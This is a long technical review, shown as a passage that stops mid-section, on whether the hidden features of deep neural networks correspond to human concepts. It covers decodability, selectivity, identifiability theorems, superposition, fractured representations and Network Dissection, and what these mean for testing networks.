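# Whether the hidden features of deep networks match human concepts, and what testing can assume about it

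## What it would mean for a hidden feature to match a concept

A deep neural network is a program that computes its output from its input in a series of stages, using numbers set by training instead of rules written by a programmer. These networks classify images, steer experimental cars and produce text. The stages between input and output are called hidden layers, but anyone who has the network can run it on a photograph and print every number it computes. It is much less clear what those numbers stand for. Many methods for testing, verifying and monitoring networks assume that certain quantities in the hidden layers stand for human concepts, such as "pedestrian", "wheel" or "harmful request". If that assumption is right, an engineer can check the inside of a network against a list of things that matter on the road or in a conversation, but if it is wrong, the network can pass the same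 check while behaviour that matters goes untested.

### From an image to lists of numbers

The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest alone:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

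The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights *w* and constants *b* in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) uses a network small enough to follow by hand, which classifies handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. Its input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, given as a list of 784 brightness values. The first hidden layer turns these into 5,408 activations, the second reduces those to 42, and the output layer uses the 42 to compute ten scores, one per digit. Different pictures produce different lists of 42 numbers from the same 42 neurons, and the output depends on the picture only through that list. Language models process text in much the same way, except that they first split it into words or fragments of words, and each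 layer produces one list for every fragment.

In this report, a "hidden feature" is any quantity computed from a hidden layer and treated as a unit. It can be the activation of a single neuron or a weighted combination of activations, such as 0.8 times one plus 0.5 times another minus 0.2 times a third. Such a combination is called a direction and, like a neuron, gives a single number for each input. Gu and Tresp (2020) look for concepts in these combinations in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*. A layer has infinitely many directions, and a network can use overlapping ones to represent more features than the layer has neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers also train second models that rewrite activations as a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and these entries count as hidden features too.

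That definition deliberately leaves out meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, lists several rival definitions of "feature", one of which requires a meaningful input pattern that a person could put into words. Under that rival definition, every feature automatically matches a concept, so there is nothing left to investigate. A concept is a category or property that people can name and recognise in inputs. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires only one person who uses the concept and can communicate about it. "Pedestrian" meets this requirement, but a regularity in the texture of knitwear that nobody has noticed does not, however well it predicts sweaters.

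### Why testers look inside at all

Testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests has run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its value with a program whose fault appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in four billion of using that number, but a coverage report shows that the faulty branch has never run, so the tester can write a test that reaches it. Aviation guidelines for the most critical airborne software also call for tests in which every decision in the code takes every possible outcome.

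This works because a programmer wrote each statement for a reason, and in a well-run project one can trace that reason to a written requirement. A network has no such statements, and no one can point to the numbers that implement "brake for pedestrians". The network's code is a long run of multiplications and additions that goes through the same steps whatever the input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input was enough for 100% code coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), by engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, reports that one test case can give full structural coverage and that nobody can trace a requirement to the weights, because people cannot interpret them.

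Testers can compare a network's outputs with labels without looking inside it. But people have to supply the labels, at some expense, and even a large labelled sample contains a tiny fraction of the situations a car will meet. Testers therefore look for something inside the network that can serve the purpose that statements serve in testing ordinary code. A given test must either exercise it or leave it alone, and it must correspond to something in the requirements. Neurons meet the first condition, because a single input that ran all the code pushed fewer than 10% of them above the threshold that Pei and colleagues set. Whether neurons meet the second condition depends on what they represent, if anything.

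### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose an engineer reports that a neuron in a driving network "represents people". The report could be making any of five claims:

1. Decodability: from the activations of the layer, one can work out whether a person is in the image.
2. Selectivity: the neuron responds to people and to little else.
3. Use: the network's output depends on the neuron.
4. Completeness: every concept that matters for the task has a feature of its own, "person" being one of many.
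5. Generalisation: the match holds on new data, beyond the images on which the engineer established it.

Neuroscientists have had the same trouble with brains. They often say that a patch of the brain represents faces, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of evidence behind that statement. Sensitivity means that the patch's activity carries information about faces, and specificity means that the activity varies with little else. Invariance means that changes of lighting or position don't alter the response, and functionality means that the rest of the brain uses the activity. Sensitivity is close to decodability, specificity and invariance together make up selectivity, and functionality is use.

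Decodability is the weakest of the five claims, and whether it holds depends on the decoder. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much further processing. The usual standard is therefore a linear decoder, which is a direction with a threshold. Baker and colleagues treat actual use as a separate matter, because even a state that carries relevant information in an easily readable form may have no effect on behaviour.

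*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from the philosopher Harding: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The paper drops the third criterion on the ground that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, but the criterion seems hard to do without in testing. When the "person" neuron fires on a shop-window mannequin, a tester can record an error or decide that the neuron represented human-shaped objects all along. A tester who has not fixed the concept beforehand can explain away every failure like this.

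### A neuron that fires for people

In a set of 10,000 images, a neuron might fire (have an activation above some threshold) on 900 of the 1,000 that show a person and on 900 of the 9,000 that don't.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in image | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No person in image | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

The neuron fires on 90% of the images that contain a person, but it is a worse person detector than that figure suggests, because only half of the images it fires on contain one. Using it to label the 10,000 images would give the right answer for 9,000 of them, the same number as labelling every image "no person".

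Pohl and colleagues measure sensitivity as I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about a property *s* that the response *r* removes. Without the neuron's response, the uncertainty about whether an image shows a person is 0.469 bits. Knowing whether the neuron fired reduces it to 0.258 bits. The sensitivity is therefore 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the neuron provides plenty of information about whether a person is present but is well short of matching the concept.

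Somebody might call this a person neuron because of the images that activate it most strongly. A long-standing way to name a neuron, which Gu and Tresp write out as a formula, is to run a large set of images through the network, pick the few with the highest activations and see what they have in common. Suppose the activation reaches 9 or 10 for people standing upright in good light, and stays between 1 and 3 for mannequins, coat stands and tree trunks. The ten strongest images then all show people, and quite possibly the strongest two hundred do too. This is evidence that activation strength is related to people, since if it weren't, all ten images would show people only about once in a thousand tries. But those ten are only about the top half of one percent of the 1,800 images on which the neuron fires. The 900 false alarms rank lower, and the 100 missed people never enter the ranking.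 Ten images drawn at random from the 1,800 would have included about five with nobody in them.

The figures also depend on where the images come from. Suppose the neuron still fires on 90% of images with people and 10% of those without, but the images now come from a road where one in a hundred shows a person. In 10,000 images, it fires on 90 with people and 990 without, so 8% of the images it fires on show a person.

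A worse case is a neuron that never had anything to do with people. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experimenter looking for the brain's response to ripeness in apples, using only a variety that is red when ripe. A response to redness would pass every test, and the experimenter would need apples that can be ripe and green to expose it. Freiesleben gives a similar example for networks. If basketballs are the only orange things in a set of labelled images, a direction fitted to "basketball" may be a direction for "orange". More images of the same sort will not help, so the tester has to think of the confound and find inputs that have one property without the other.

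These counts don't measure whether the network uses the neuron to produce its output. Testing that requires an intervention, such as holding the neuron at zero and checking whether the output changes. Freiesleben accepts that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it also removes or changes the concept's contribution to the prediction.

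### Which claim a tester needs

Not every purpose requires all five claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from evidence for one standing in for another.

| Purpose | Claims it rests on | What can happen if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flag inputs that contain a concept, whatever the network does with it | Decodability, generalisation | No alarm on unfamiliar inputs |
| Change behaviour by switching a feature off | Use, selectivity | No change, or damage to unrelated behaviour |
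| Prove a rule such as "if the person feature is on, the car brakes" | Selectivity, generalisation | The proof is valid for the feature and not for people |
| Measure which situations a test suite has exercised | Selectivity, use, completeness, generalisation | A full score with important situations untested |
| Conclude that a harmful concept plays no part in an output | Completeness, use, generalisation | A missing label passes for a missing concept |

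The person neuron does the most harm when a proof relies on it. Suppose an engineer proves that the car brakes whenever the neuron fires. The 900 false alarms then cause some needless braking, but the theorem does not guarantee that the car brakes for the 100 people the neuron fails to detect.

Completeness tends to get the least attention, perhaps because one cannot establish it by studying any single feature. Freiesleben re-examined a well-known early experiment that compared the units of image classifiers with regions that people had labelled in the images, and found that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit, even though an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. Concepts without a unit may still have a direction, but a test suite that counts units would miss them.

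### Where the assumption came from

The correspondence assumption is that a network's hidden features match concepts. Berthier and colleagues state a version of it as a condition of their test method. More often researchers leave it unstated, and Freiesleben complains that they remain vague about what they mean by it.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, trace the idea that hidden features match human concepts to the early literature on deep learning, including a 2009 monograph by Yoshua Bengio and a 2015 survey by Yann LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The idea was that a network could not solve a problem as hard as recognising a cat without forming intelligible intermediate steps, such as whiskers and paws. Visualisations seemed to support this. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues visualised a neuron that appeared to stand for faces, and in 2014 Matthew Zeiler and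 Rob Fergus showed units in a vision network that each responded to images with something in common. This work led to the textbook account, in which early layers detect edges and colours, middle layers combine them into parts such as noses and wheels, and late layers combine the parts into faces and cars.

Pei and colleagues applied the idea that neurons match concepts to testing. They drew a small network with neurons labeled "Nose" and "Red", and argued that ordinary tests would hardly ever activate the two together, so they could miss an error such as mistaking a red-nosed clown for a car. In a footnote, they concede that one cannot always map a neuron to a particular object or property. Without the labels, a tester can still tell that a combination of active neurons is rare, but not whether it corresponds to a clown or to anything else a camera might capture.

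This picture has some support. In *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, Lee and Vijayan (2024) grouped an image classifier's activations into 1,000 clusters at each of four depths and used only the clusters to predict which of 78 kinds of object an image showed. Accuracy rose from 22% at the shallowest depth to 27%, 47% and then 80% at the deepest, compared with just over 1% for random guessing. Object categories were therefore easier to decode from later layers, but this doesn't establish whether the middle layers contain features for parts such as noses and wheels. Lee and Vijayan call their clusters "symbols" rather than concepts because people need not recognise what they stand for.

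Browne and Swift concluded in 2020 that nobody had reliably shown that the intelligible intermediate steps exist, and that researchers had quietly stopped claiming that they do. The reasoning behind the claim has lasted better. In Freiesleben's reconstruction, networks now do tasks that only people could do before, and people do those tasks using concepts, so the networks must have developed the same concepts. The last step is weak. A classifier that tells sweaters from shoes might rely on their outlines, on pleats and laces, on a knitted texture that people ignore, or on backgrounds that happen to go with each in the training images, and any of the four would give the right answers on those images.

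## Why correct outputs do not determine the hidden features

The classifier of sweaters and shoes could reach its right answers in at least four ways. Even giving the right answer on every possible input does not, in general, determine a network's hidden features. A later layer can undo what an earlier layer does to the activations, so two networks can agree on every output and still have quite different hidden features.

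### Two networks with the same outputs

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU. Collect the weights into the hidden layer in a matrix W₁ and the weights out of it in a matrix W₂. The hidden activations for an input x are then h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h. Now pick any invertible matrix Q, which is a way of mixing the activations that a second matrix, Q⁻¹, reverses. Inserting both changes nothing:

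W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The right-hand side describes another network, with incoming weights QW₁ and outgoing weights W₂Q⁻¹. It has the same output as the original network for every input, but its hidden activations are Qh instead of h.

Suppose the first network has a neuron *p* that responds to pedestrians and a neuron *v* that responds to vehicles, and its braking score is *p*. A mixing matrix can turn these into the neurons *p* + *v* and *p* − *v*. The second network then computes the score as ½(*p* + *v*) + ½(*p* − *v*), which equals *p*. Only the first network has a pedestrian neuron, but no set of test images, however large, can distinguish the two by their outputs.

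A ReLU blocks most mixing of this kind because it acts on each neuron separately. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) lists two changes that leave the function of any fully connected ReLU network unchanged: reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number α while dividing its outgoing weights by α. Rescaling leaves the function unchanged because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for positive α.

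Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.4 for some photograph and an outgoing weight of 3, so it adds 1.2 to a neuron in the next layer. Doubling its incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 raises the activation to 0.8, but the neuron still adds 1.2. Some measures of test coverage count a neuron as exercised when its activation exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. With that threshold, the photograph exercises the neuron only in the changed network, although both networks give the same output for every input.

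Rescaling also changes principal components. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Suppose two neurons' activations each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The first component weights them equally. Doubling one neuron's activations raises its variance to 4 and the covariance to 1, and the first component becomes 0.96 times the doubled neuron plus 0.29 times the other. In the original units, the first neuron's weight is now 6.6 times the second's. A tester who divides the component into intervals and checks that the test images reach each one would therefore sort the same images differently in two networks that compute the same function. Standardising the activations first, by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard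 deviation, prevents this.

Reordering and rescaling alone do not undermine the idea that a neuron stands for a concept, because the neuron still responds to the same images and ranks them in the same order. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) examines conditions under which a network's function determines all its weights, apart from these two changes. The outputs can therefore sometimes determine the neurons, but only if the function is known well enough and the network has no further symmetries. Practical networks are usually far larger than their task requires, and testers see a finite set of images.

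Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, exploit both gaps. If a network has more neurons than it needs, one can insert neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Neither step changes the function the network computes. An inserted neuron could detect pedestrians perfectly and have no influence on the car. A duplicated neuron counts twice in a principal component analysis, even after standardisation.

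An experiment by Braun and colleagues illustrates the second gap. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. Every image in the training set kept its predicted label. The outputs match less strictly than before, since the exact scores could change as long as the labels did not. Ordinary training would not produce such a picture either, but anyone who infers sensible hidden features from correct labels has to explain what rules out cases like this.

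Braun and colleagues prove that, in linear networks with one hidden layer, good performance on new data does not determine the hidden features. They also prove that whether resistance to noise constrains these features depends on where the noise enters. Noise in the input affects the output only through the product of the weight matrices, W₂W₁, so it cannot favour one hidden layer over another with the same product. Noise in the weights disturbs each layer separately, and the expected error then grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the outgoing weights. In all the networks that minimise this error, the training data alone determine which inputs have similar hidden activations. These networks can still differ by an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer, so the features of individual neurons are not determined.

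### What identifiability theorems promise

Statisticians call hidden quantities identifiable if enough data would determine them, apart from some simple ambiguity such as their order. For a network, one might hope to determine either the factors that generated the data, such as the position and colour of an object, or the representation that a second network would learn from the same data. Theorems about one do not automatically apply to the other.

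A representation is disentangled if each hidden feature follows one factor and ignores the rest. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning one from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. An example with two factors shows why. Suppose a picture depends on an object's height *a* and tilt *b*, which vary independently along bell curves of the same width, centred on zero. The combinations (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent, with the same bell curves. A process that starts from these combinations and converts them back to height and tilt produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no one can tell from the pictures alone which pair generated them.

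The proof extends this to other distributions by stretching each factor to follow a bell curve, rotating, and undoing the stretch. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), concludes that a representation that is disentangled for one of the two processes is entangled for the other, because changing a single factor of the other process changes every feature. Researchers in independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, had met the same obstacle for nonlinear mixtures in the 1990s.

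Extra information can remove the obstacle, and in 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues gave one set of conditions under which it does. Each example must come with a further observation, such as a class label or a time. Given that observation, the factors must be independent of one another, and their distribution must change enough as the observation changes. A suitable model can then recover the factors up to simple transformations. These conditions concern the world as well as the model, and it is hard to see how a tester would check them for street scenes. Pedestrians and crossings do not vary independently, and neither do rain and headlights.

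Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, address the comparison between networks. They show that a large family of models determine their representation up to a linear map. The argument covers models that score an answer *y* to an input *x* by multiplying two lists of numbers, f(x)·g(y), and turn the scores into probabilities. In a classifier, f(x) is the last hidden layer and g(y) holds the output weights for answer *y*. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of *y* and some reference answer *y₀* is

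f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second network gives the same probabilities for every input, these logarithms are the same in both networks for every answer. If both networks also have as many independent differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the layer has neurons, solving the equations shows that the second network's hidden layer is A·f(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for all inputs.

A small classifier can fail to meet this condition. The digit classifier of Berthier and colleagues has 42 neurons in its last hidden layer and ten possible answers. Ten answers give only nine independent differences, so equal probabilities would determine nine dimensions of that layer and leave the other 33 undetermined. A language model is much more likely to meet the condition, because it chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments and usually has far fewer neurons than that in its last hidden layer.

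A match "up to a linear map" guarantees little about single neurons, because A mixes neurons just as Q does. Each neuron in the second network is a weighted sum of the first network's neurons, so the first may have *p* and *v* where the second has *p* + *v* and *p* − *v*. Evidence that a neuron in one network is selective for pedestrians is therefore not evidence that any neuron in the other is.

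A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a labelled concept from a hidden layer. If a linear probe with weights *w* works on the first network, then one with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀ*w* gives the same reading on the second for every input. Linear probes can therefore decode the same concepts from both networks with the same accuracy, although the tester has to refit the probe for each. In the terms of the previous section, an invertible linear map preserves decodability but can destroy the selectivity of neurons.

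Agreement between networks also does not show that their features match the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes this point about the result of Roeder and colleagues, and tries to connect learned representations with the true factors under assumptions about how the data arise. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) narrows the remaining ambiguity between networks. It relaxes the definitions of identifiability to allow a small error and proves that, where the ambiguity is a rigid motion such as a rotation, linear independent component analysis can reduce it to the order and sign of the features. Experiments on pre-trained models gave a similar result. If this holds widely, two teams could extract matching lists of features from two networks and still not know whether any of those features corresponds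 to a human concept such as a pedestrian.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, so a weighted sum of activations measures how strongly a concept is present. This would explain why linear probes so often succeed. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues fits well with the hypothesis, because under the theorem two networks share directions rather than neurons. But the theorem doesn't imply the hypothesis, since a layer can be determined up to a linear map and still contain no direction for "pedestrian". *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need* mentions work that found nonlinear representations, and the essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the more ambitious view that a network's activity breaks down completely into linear features.

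### Five features in two dimensions

A layer of *m* neurons has only *m* directions at right angles to one another, which is why superposition involves overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in a deliberately tiny model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The model squeezes a list x of *n* features into *m* hidden neurons and tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible. The features are given in advance as the entries of x, so the model can show how a network stores features but not whether they match human concepts.

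With five features and two neurons, each feature gets an arrow in a plane. An even arrangement spaces the arrows 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. For arrows of length 1, the overlap between neighbours is the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31, and between arrows further apart it is about −0.81. When one feature is present, its neighbours therefore pick up a false signal of 0.31 before the ReLU. Lengthening every arrow to 1.20 and setting every entry of b to −0.45 cancels that signal and restores the true feature to 1. The same settings do badly when features coincide:

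| Features present, each at strength 1 | Restored values of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, both features that are present disappear, and feature 2, which is absent, appears instead. A tester who tried the five features one at a time would find no fault.

This is why sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent, makes superposition worthwhile. If each of the five features is present independently 5% of the time, two or more coincide in about 2% of inputs. At 50%, they coincide in 81%, and the model would do better to give two features a neuron's worth of space each and drop the other three. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a range in between. Once the model represents more features than it has neurons, their arrows have to overlap,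 and it may still leave some features out. For a tester, the omitted features are probably worse than the overlapping ones, because there is no direction to find. The degree of superposition can also depend on training as well as the data. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), it changes with weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

Nothing in the pentagon model makes features line up with single neurons. Its hidden layer has no ReLU, so turning all five arrows by the same angle doesn't change x′. With a ReLU on the hidden layer, the directions can matter. For example, two neurons might compute *p* + *v* and *p* − *v*. When *p* = 0 and *v* = 1, they give 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. When *p* = ½ and *v* = ½, they also give 1 and 0, so the next layer receives the same numbers for a vehicle and for a weaker mixture of vehicle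 and pedestrian. Putting *p* and *v* on separate neurons avoids this, which is a reason for training to line features up with neurons, at least in layers where each neuron passes through its own nonlinearity.

Features do not always align with individual neurons. In one of the toy models, the same layer often contains both neurons that respond to one feature and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and this mixture of neurons to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure about the geometry. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition real networks contain.

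### The same skull, drawn twice

The elephant and pentagon examples are constructed. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks produced by two actual search processes, on a task small enough to check every input and inspect every neuron.

Each of their networks draws one picture, pixel by pixel. The input is a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the output is the pixel's colour. Colouring each pixel by the activation of a hidden neuron gives a second picture, which shows the neuron's response to every input. The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" images. Visitors chose the images they liked from a screen of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm made variants of the underlying networks, adding neurons and connections over time. Over many generations, visitors arrived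 at a skull, a butterfly and an apple without setting out to breed any particular picture.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote these three networks as ordinary layered ones that perform the same computation. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy each picture, using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the standard training method. The copied pictures look identical to the originals.

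The two skull networks differ greatly in their hidden layers. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and nothing is symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth or closes an eye, while changing a weight in the copy smears the skull. They call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

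The copy might have the same features as the Picbreeder network, mixed across its neurons by some matrix Q. Kumar and colleagues tried principal component analysis, which made the copy look slightly more orderly, but nowhere near as orderly as the original. They also shifted groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and again only the original changed coherently. These results make a hidden orderly version unlikely but don't rule it out, since, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, principal components are one choice among many. Networks with only ReLU neurons gave the same result.

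The pictures cover the entire range of inputs, so comparing the two skull networks on every pixel would test their outputs completely. It still would not show whether either network has a feature for the mouth.

The evidence is more limited as a guide to what training generally produces. It covers three pictures, and orderliness is judged mostly by eye. The comparison also favours Picbreeder, because its visitors kept pictures that tidy networks happened to draw. Gradient descent isn't the only cause, since earlier work that used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm with a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that aiming at a single objective matters more.

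Kumar and colleagues extend the hypothesis to language models on weaker evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. That could come from separate mechanisms for adding different things, but the test observed only outputs, and as the skull example shows, outputs reveal little about mechanisms. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They reply that the fracture may persist even when the answers are correct. That is possible, but it also means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis.

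### Replies and follow-ups

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) find in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can reach more orderly solutions under the right conditions. They repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures nearly duplicated those of another neuron in the same layer, then retrained the remaining network. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture, and networks with more or fewer layers were less orderly. Their score is the share of weights that can be changed slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object, so it measures tolerance of small changes more directly than a match with concepts.

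In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original researchers, try to make a network's activations more regular. They train a second, small network to compress the first one's activations, and penalise the first when its activations don't compress well. They standardise each neuron's activations beforehand, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by rescaling them. The resulting butterfly networks have more symmetric neurons, though not for every random starting point, and draw the butterfly's body slightly less well. On a small arithmetic task, the best version of the method cut the typical training time before the network solved unseen problems from 98,000 steps to 8,000. More regular activations may therefore help with learning, but they don't necessarily represent concepts that people can name.

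Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on large language models mixed. Several groups have found that models place days of the week, colours and counts along smooth curves or surfaces in activation space, which looks orderly, if not always linear. But Sheppard and colleagues also cite an 18.3% drop in how well GPT-5 follows instructions when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect order. If the process that generates the data has independent parts, a network can track each part in its own set of directions, which takes far fewer dimensions than tracking every combination. For five parts with three states each, it takes ten dimensions instead of 243. This reduction depends on the parts being independent, and people may not have words for those parts.

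Disordered hidden features can cause errors after further training, even in a network whose outputs were correct beforehand. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that a single later weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. They trained other networks to compute the same function from examples. Then they retrained all the networks on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times. On negative inputs, which the retraining did not include, the hand-built network stayed close to correct while the trained ones drifted away. The hand-built network's advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps, and it disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth, which lacks the symmetry of |x|.

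The Picbreeder networks also held up better when retrained. After repeated retraining on the region around the mouth, the Picbreeder skull kept the rest of its face, while the trained copy lost it. But adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations are equivalent on everything one observes but differ under intervention. If a developer updates a driving network with new motorway data, the tests it passed before the update are weak evidence of how it will handle city streets afterwards.

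Correct outputs alone do not guarantee that a network's hidden features match human concepts. A valid argument that they match also needs premises about the data, the architecture or the noise, which a tester would have to establish separately. But proving that a tangled network can exist does not show that training is likely to produce one. Training favours some solutions over others, and Braun and colleagues note that in large networks it may well favour those with small weights, which in their linear case are the ones whose structure follows the task. The equations do not determine how far a particular trained network has gone in that direction, so this is an empirical question about that network.

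## What individual neurons respond to

The obvious way to find out what a trained network has learned is to run many inputs through it and note which ones make each neuron fire. Researchers have done this for more than a decade, with very different results. Studies of language models in 2023 could explain hardly any neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Over those three years, the networks, the tools, the units counted and the standard for an explanation all changed.

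### Random directions and labelled pixels

Looking for what the images that most activate a neuron have in common is informative only if the same method works less well for other quantities in the layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using images that the networks had not seen in training. They compared the top images for single neurons with the top images for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the activations in a layer. In a classifier of handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a diagonal stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Neither kind of set looked more coherent than the other, in this network or in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They concluded that the meaning probably lies in the layer's activations as a whole rather than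 in single neurons.

They judged coherence by eye, however, and any layer that gives similar images similar activations will produce coherent-looking sets for most directions. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours appears. The networks they examined apply the same neuron at every position in an image, which produces a coarse map of activations. Bau and colleagues enlarged this map to the size of the image, kept the positions where the activation was in the neuron's top 0.5%, and compared that region with each labelled one:

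overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Bau and colleagues added up the pixels over all the relevant images and called the neuron a detector of a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. Freiesleben considers this cut-off far too low. How lenient it is depends on the size of the concept. Suppose the neuron's region covers 0.5% of the pixels. If the concept also covers 0.5%, the neuron passes when only about 8% of its region falls on the concept. If the concept covers 15%, the neuron fails even when its whole region falls on the concept, because the overlap cannot exceed 0.033. A count of detectors therefore includes very poor matches to small concepts and is biased against large ones. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the counts but leave the ranking of networks the same, which supports their comparisons between networks but not any particular count.

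Human raters also checked the labels. For neurons that people had been able to interpret in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the disagreements would matter for driving. For example, the method labelled one neuron "crosswalk", while the human annotator had written "horizontal lines".

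In the study's most informative test, Bau and colleagues mixed the activations of that last layer's 256 neurons with a random rotation, which leaves the outputs unchanged, like the matrices Q in the previous section. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, found a significant drop in a second network as well. Neurons are therefore not just arbitrary directions, contrary to what Szegedy and colleagues had concluded, and training seems to line up some concepts with them. But a fifth as many concepts still had a detector after the random rotation, so a single match above the cut-off is weak evidence about a neuron.

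The alignment also depends on how a network was built. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that standardises activations, considerably reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same. Making the layer three times as wide produced more detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts.

### From a match to a detector

A neuron's activations can overlap with lamps in images more than chance would predict, and the neuron can still detect lamps poorly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had made the bolder claim that object detectors arise in a network trained only to classify scenes. They counted a neuron as a detector if people gave the same label to more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly.

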